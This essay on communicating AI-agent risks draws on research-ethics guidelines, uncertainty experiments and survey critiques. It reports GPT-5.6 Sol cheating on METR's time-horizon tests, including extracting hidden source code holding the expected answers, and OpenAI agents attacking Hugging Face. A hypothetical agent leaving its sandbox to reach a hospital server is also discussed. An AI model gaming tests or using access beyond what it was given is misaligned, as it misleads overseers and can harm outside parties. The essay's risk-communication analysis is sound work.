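| Claim | What may happen, and to whom | "AI agents are dangerous" |
| Conditions | The system, the setting and the safeguards | Leaving out that the agent was in a sandbox |
| Number or range | How likely the harm is, per run, project or year | A percentage with no period attached |
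| Quality of the evidence | Where the number comes from | A guess that looks like a measurement |
| Dissent | Who disagrees, and why | "Experts disagree" |
| Date | When someone made the judgement | An old judgement in the present tense |
| What would change it | Findings that would raise or lower the risk | "More research is needed" |

A correct statistic can still mislead people. In 1995, British authorities warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the scare led to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Describing the risk as "2 in 7,000" would have frightened far fewer people than saying it had "doubled".

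Strand and Oughton cite the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an accident that people have blamed on ignored evidence. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The participants in the discussion compared temperatures only for earlier flights with damaged seals, and among those flights temperature seemed to make little difference. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four of the coldest launches had seal damage, compared with three of the other twenty. A research group makes the same mistake if it describes only the runs in which its AI agent misbehaved.

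Strand and Oughton also report a claim that mothers in the Arctic stopped breast-feeding because they worried about heavy metals and radioactive substances in their milk, although experts thought the benefits to the child far outweighed the danger. If the claim is right, a true statement about contamination did harm because it didn't compare the danger with the benefits of breast-feeding. A risk statement should therefore tell readers what they can sensibly do, even if that means changing nothing.

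Few people will read all seven parts. Strand and Oughton reproduce Dutch guidance on disclosing uncertainty progressively, with the main message first and more detail for those who want it. The short version has to be consistent with the long one, and in press releases it often isn't.

### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can do

METR's "time horizon" for an AI model is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

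| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the range extends beyond five years of full-time work.

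The headline "OpenAI's new AI can work alone for seven weeks" would be misleading, even though 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. It uses the figure that gives credit for cheating, presents the time a person would need as the time the model works, and omits that the model would fail half the time. It also omits METR's own assessment of the number.

Choosing the lowest figure to reassure people would be just as selective. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but compares the spread of results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. Its headline is lively and accurate, and eWeek's more sober headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), is accurate too.

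A sound statement takes a paragraph:

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. It could not get a reliable answer because the model often cheated. The estimates range from about 11 hours of skilled human work if cheating counts as failure to more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. A test that left no room for cheating would give a better estimate.

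The paragraph includes no dissent because METR reported none. A writer who looks for disagreement and finds none should not invent it for balance.

METR disclosed its own interests well. It said that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It said both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that it had not changed any conclusions because of it. But it added that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

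### Whether admitting uncertainty loses trust

Researchers may leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence explaining that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was statistically significant. The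 sentence also lowered trust in the report's writers, from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range left it unchanged.

Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations, while stating the uncertainty in a sentence lowered it by 0.55. The pattern held for immigration, which divides the British public, and people's prior attitudes did not change how they reacted to uncertainty. On the BBC website, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

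Two smaller findings are useful for drafting risk statements. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so a researcher who relies on that word has told readers very little about the uncertainty. Readers also hardly distinguished a wide range from a narrow one when they had nothing to compare it with. A group that gives a very wide range should therefore say that it is wide.

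*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result from 12 countries. In spring 2020, 10,519 people read that about 17 per cent of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also read the range, 10 to 34 per cent, and others read a sentence about the uncertainty. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a further study of 2,309 people in Britain, ranges also had little effect on trust in projections of future deaths.

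Kerr and colleagues, however, cite another study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists. In the research reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

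These experiments also concern official statistics backed by ample data. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, about a number, from indirect uncertainty, about the evidence behind it, and tested only the direct kind. Much of the uncertainty about harm from AI agents is indirect. The experiments support giving a range when the group has one, but they do not justify inventing one just because readers trust ranges more than admissions of ignorance.

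AI researchers may also start with less public trust than other scientists. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 found less trust in AI scientists than in climate scientists or scientists in general, mostly because people feared that AI research had unintended consequences. A researcher who never mentions unintended consequences is unlikely to reassure people who fear them.

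### Words for probabilities

People read very different probabilities into words such as "likely", though these words seem to avoid false precision. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent.

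Readers can misinterpret words like "very likely" even when a report defines them. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent and prints the definition in its reports. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from those reports to people in 24 countries and found that they generally read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. People understood the sentences better when the numbers appeared next to the words. A research group can do the same by writing "unlikely (less than 10 per cent)".

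### Experiments with messages about AI

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, mostly in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers then asked different combinations of three questions: how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

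Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this difference.

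This is good evidence that alarming headlines do not make readers less worried about other risks, at least soon after reading. The critics are also concerned about ministers, editors and funders, who have limited time and money. The ratings cannot show how these people would divide their attention, because a participant can give every risk a high rating.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much bigger shift. It compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe if AI development continues unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject moved less. The study had no control group, and the starting median of 50 per cent suggests an unusually worried audience. One of the authors, Nate Soares, works for the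 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

Written arguments seem to have less effect. In AI Impacts' informal survey, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimate of the risk, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. When the organisers included counterarguments in a small round, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it, and a message that persuades people only when they hear no counterarguments is a poor basis for policy.

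*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* found that telling people about a scientific consensus indirectly increased their support for AI research. Researchers who warn about a permanent loss of control cannot honestly use this method, since they have no consensus to report.

### Survey numbers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a survey in which AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of them answered 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already believed in existential risk.

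The median answer was 5 per cent when the question did not specify how AI would cause the disaster, but 10 per cent when it named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a disaster from any cause. Different researchers answered the two versions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine.

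Some researchers in the same survey estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined forecasts put a 50% chance on the first by 2047 and on the second by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people also gave quite different probabilities depending on whether they answered with a slider, buttons or a text box.

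An average can also describe a view that nobody holds. If 90 experts put a risk at 1 per cent and 10 put it at 90 per cent, the mean is 9.9 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. Neither figure shows that the experts form two camps, or which camp has the better reasons. If most of the experts formed their opinions by reading the same few essays, their hundred answers contain much less information than a hundred independent observations.

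Survey results also depend on who answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps people see the danger once they study the subject, or perhaps people who are already worried choose to study it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its author is not neutral between them, and writes that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic".

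A risk statement should cite a survey under dissent, to show how widely experts differ, and not as a substitute for evidence. A reader who learns only that half the experts put the probability of a harm at 5 per cent or more still doesn't know how the harm would happen or what might prevent it.

### Speaking early or late

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies that a severe enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. But that does not settle how forcefully researchers should warn about such a disaster or whom they should warn.

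People who warn early should expect that most of the harms they warn about will not happen. If a researcher gives 20 warnings about independent harms, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them happens. She would then look like an alarmist even though her estimates were accurate. It helps to say in each warning that the harm will probably not occur.

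Waiting for strong evidence can leave people unprotected, but reassuring them too soon is worse. In 2009, after months of small tremors, an Italian civil protection official told residents of L'Aquila that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. A court convicted him and six scientists in 2012. The scientists won their appeals, but his conviction stood. His reassurance rested on weak evidence, and a researcher who would hesitate to warn people on such evidence should hesitate just as much to reassure them.

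A research group can often resolve the dilemma by choosing whom to tell first. If the group's agent tries to use a password in its sandbox, the group can tell the security engineer the same day and other laboratories with similar sandboxes the same week. They can check the finding and take simple precautions. The group can wait to tell newspapers until it has repeated the result, unless the public needs to act sooner.

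### Withholding details

Under guideline 7, researchers who publish must make their results, data and code available for others to verify. But NENT also accepts the principle that science should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". The most obvious details to withhold are those that would help someone misuse a method.

In 2011, biologists had to decide how much detail to publish after two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, but it changed its mind in 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full. Nobody had found a workable way to give the details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

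In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. It feared people would use the largest version to write false news, so it held that version back and released progressively larger ones over nine months while it watched for misuse. It published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention, but they could hardly check this while the full model was withheld.

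Withholding information works best when researchers separate what people need to judge a risk from what they would need to cause the harm. For example, computer security specialists routinely tell a software maker about a flaw in private, then publish it after a repair or a fixed period, often 90 days.

| Information | Who needs it | What the group could do |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent left its scope, and in how many runs | Anyone judging the risk | Publish it |
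| The general kind of flaw it used | Other groups with sandboxes | Publish it |
| The exact flaw and the agent's code for exploiting it | The people who maintain the software | Tell them at once, and publish after a repair or an agreed deadline |
| The training method and the model's weights | Researchers who want to check the results | Let an outside reviewer repeat the tests, then decide on release |

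The last row is the hardest, because someone would need the same information to build a more dangerous agent or a surveillance tool. An outside reviewer gives readers some assurance that the results are real, though less than open publication would. The group should tell readers what it has withheld and why. Otherwise, readers may assume the published account is complete, and a group could use safety as an excuse to protect a commercial advantage.

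### Advocating a halt

Guideline 24 explicitly allows researchers to take a reasoned position on a controversial subject, so a researcher may call for a halt to some kind of AI research. She has to argue from her professional knowledge and make clear in what capacity she is speaking.

There is a good case for researchers stating their own views about a risk openly. A researcher who believes that an experiment could kill people, but publishes only a table of probabilities, withholds the conclusion that matters most to her. Busy politicians may not reach that conclusion themselves. If she states her view, readers can also take it into account when they read her evidence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

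Other researchers prefer only to inform, also with good reason. Whether to halt research depends on how much risk is acceptable and what people would lose, and a computer scientist has no special authority on either. Advocates also have a motive to choose the most persuasive message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children mobilised them most and messages about existential risk least. A campaign can reasonably act on that result, but a researcher who fears losing control of AI and talks about jobs because that message is more popular misleads people about her evidence.

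Advocacy may damage a researcher's credibility less than many fear. John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to calls for particular policies. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. The result may not hold for AI, where a demand to halt research could resemble the call for nuclear power more than a general call for action.

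Informing is not entirely neutral either, because someone has to choose which risks to describe. Both kinds of researcher can put the evidence and the recommendation in separate texts. If a colleague who opposes the halt accepts the account of the evidence as fair, the researcher has met her duty under guideline 2 and can argue as hard as she likes in the recommendation. Guideline 23 also requires her university to support researchers who face inappropriate reactions when they communicate their work.

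### Dates and revision

NENT's 2019 assessment that general AI had made little progress was fair at the time, but repeating it today without the date would badly mislead readers. The date on the statement's cover lets readers allow for its age, but NENT didn't schedule a review or name any development that would prompt one. A revision could also correct factual errors. For example, the statement dates the crash of a Boeing 737 in Ethiopia to 2018, but it happened in March 2019.

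A judgement about AI can become outdated within weeks. On 26 June 2026, METR called it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also detect worse tendencies. METR based this partly on OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use. Just over two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company was slow to trace the attack to them. METR's reasoning was sensible given what it knew in June, but anyone who relied on it in August needed to know when it was written.

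As well as setting a fixed review date, the group should list events that would make it revise the statement at once, such as an escape by a comparable agent. After each revision, it should keep the old version available and explain what changed, so that readers can see whether its judgements tend to move in one direction.

### A risk statement for the example project

The group could send this to the hospital's network staff and publish it on the project's website:

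> We plan to train an AI agent that reproduces published research and works for up to three days without supervision. If we ran it on the university's open network, it might find a password, log in to a hospital server and disrupt patient care. We think the chance of this happening during the project would be between 0.5 and 10 per cent. This range is a judgement by our group and an outside security specialist, not a measurement. The specialist thinks the upper half is more likely because the hospital shares our network, while we think the lower half is more likely because our agent's tasks do not involve hacking. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered another company's systems without permission, but they had hacking tasks and far more computing power than we have. We will therefore run our agent in a closed environment with no outside connection and no real passwords, which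 an engineer from another department will test before each stage. We expect this to make the risk much lower, but we cannot put a number on it, and stronger environments than ours have failed. We wrote this in December 2026 and will review it before each stage. We would lower our estimate for the open network if a search of the shared folders found no working passwords. We would raise it, and stop the project until we had reviewed our safeguards, if the agent tried to use a password nobody gave it or a similar agent escaped elsewhere. We hope to publish our results, so we have an interest in going ahead. You do not need to change anything now. If you see unusual activity or object to the project, please call the engineer, who can stop it.

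Inventing a figure for the closed environment would be worse than giving none, because the hospital might plan around it. The group might still be tempted to do so, since readers tend to trust a range more than an admission that nobody knows.

Permanent loss of control needs a separate statement, because the evidence is so much weaker that a shared paragraph would make one harm look too certain or the other too speculative:

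> Some researchers fear that people could permanently lose control of agents much more capable than ours, and our training method might help someone build them. Others think this depends on too many unproven steps. We know of no sound way to estimate the probability. We have not released the method and will consult an outside reviewer before deciding whether to.

Before sending either text, the group could ask someone at the hospital to read it and explain it in their own words. If that person thinks the project has up to a 10 per cent chance of disrupting the hospital, they have missed that the figure applies to an agent on the open network, and the group should rewrite the first paragraph.
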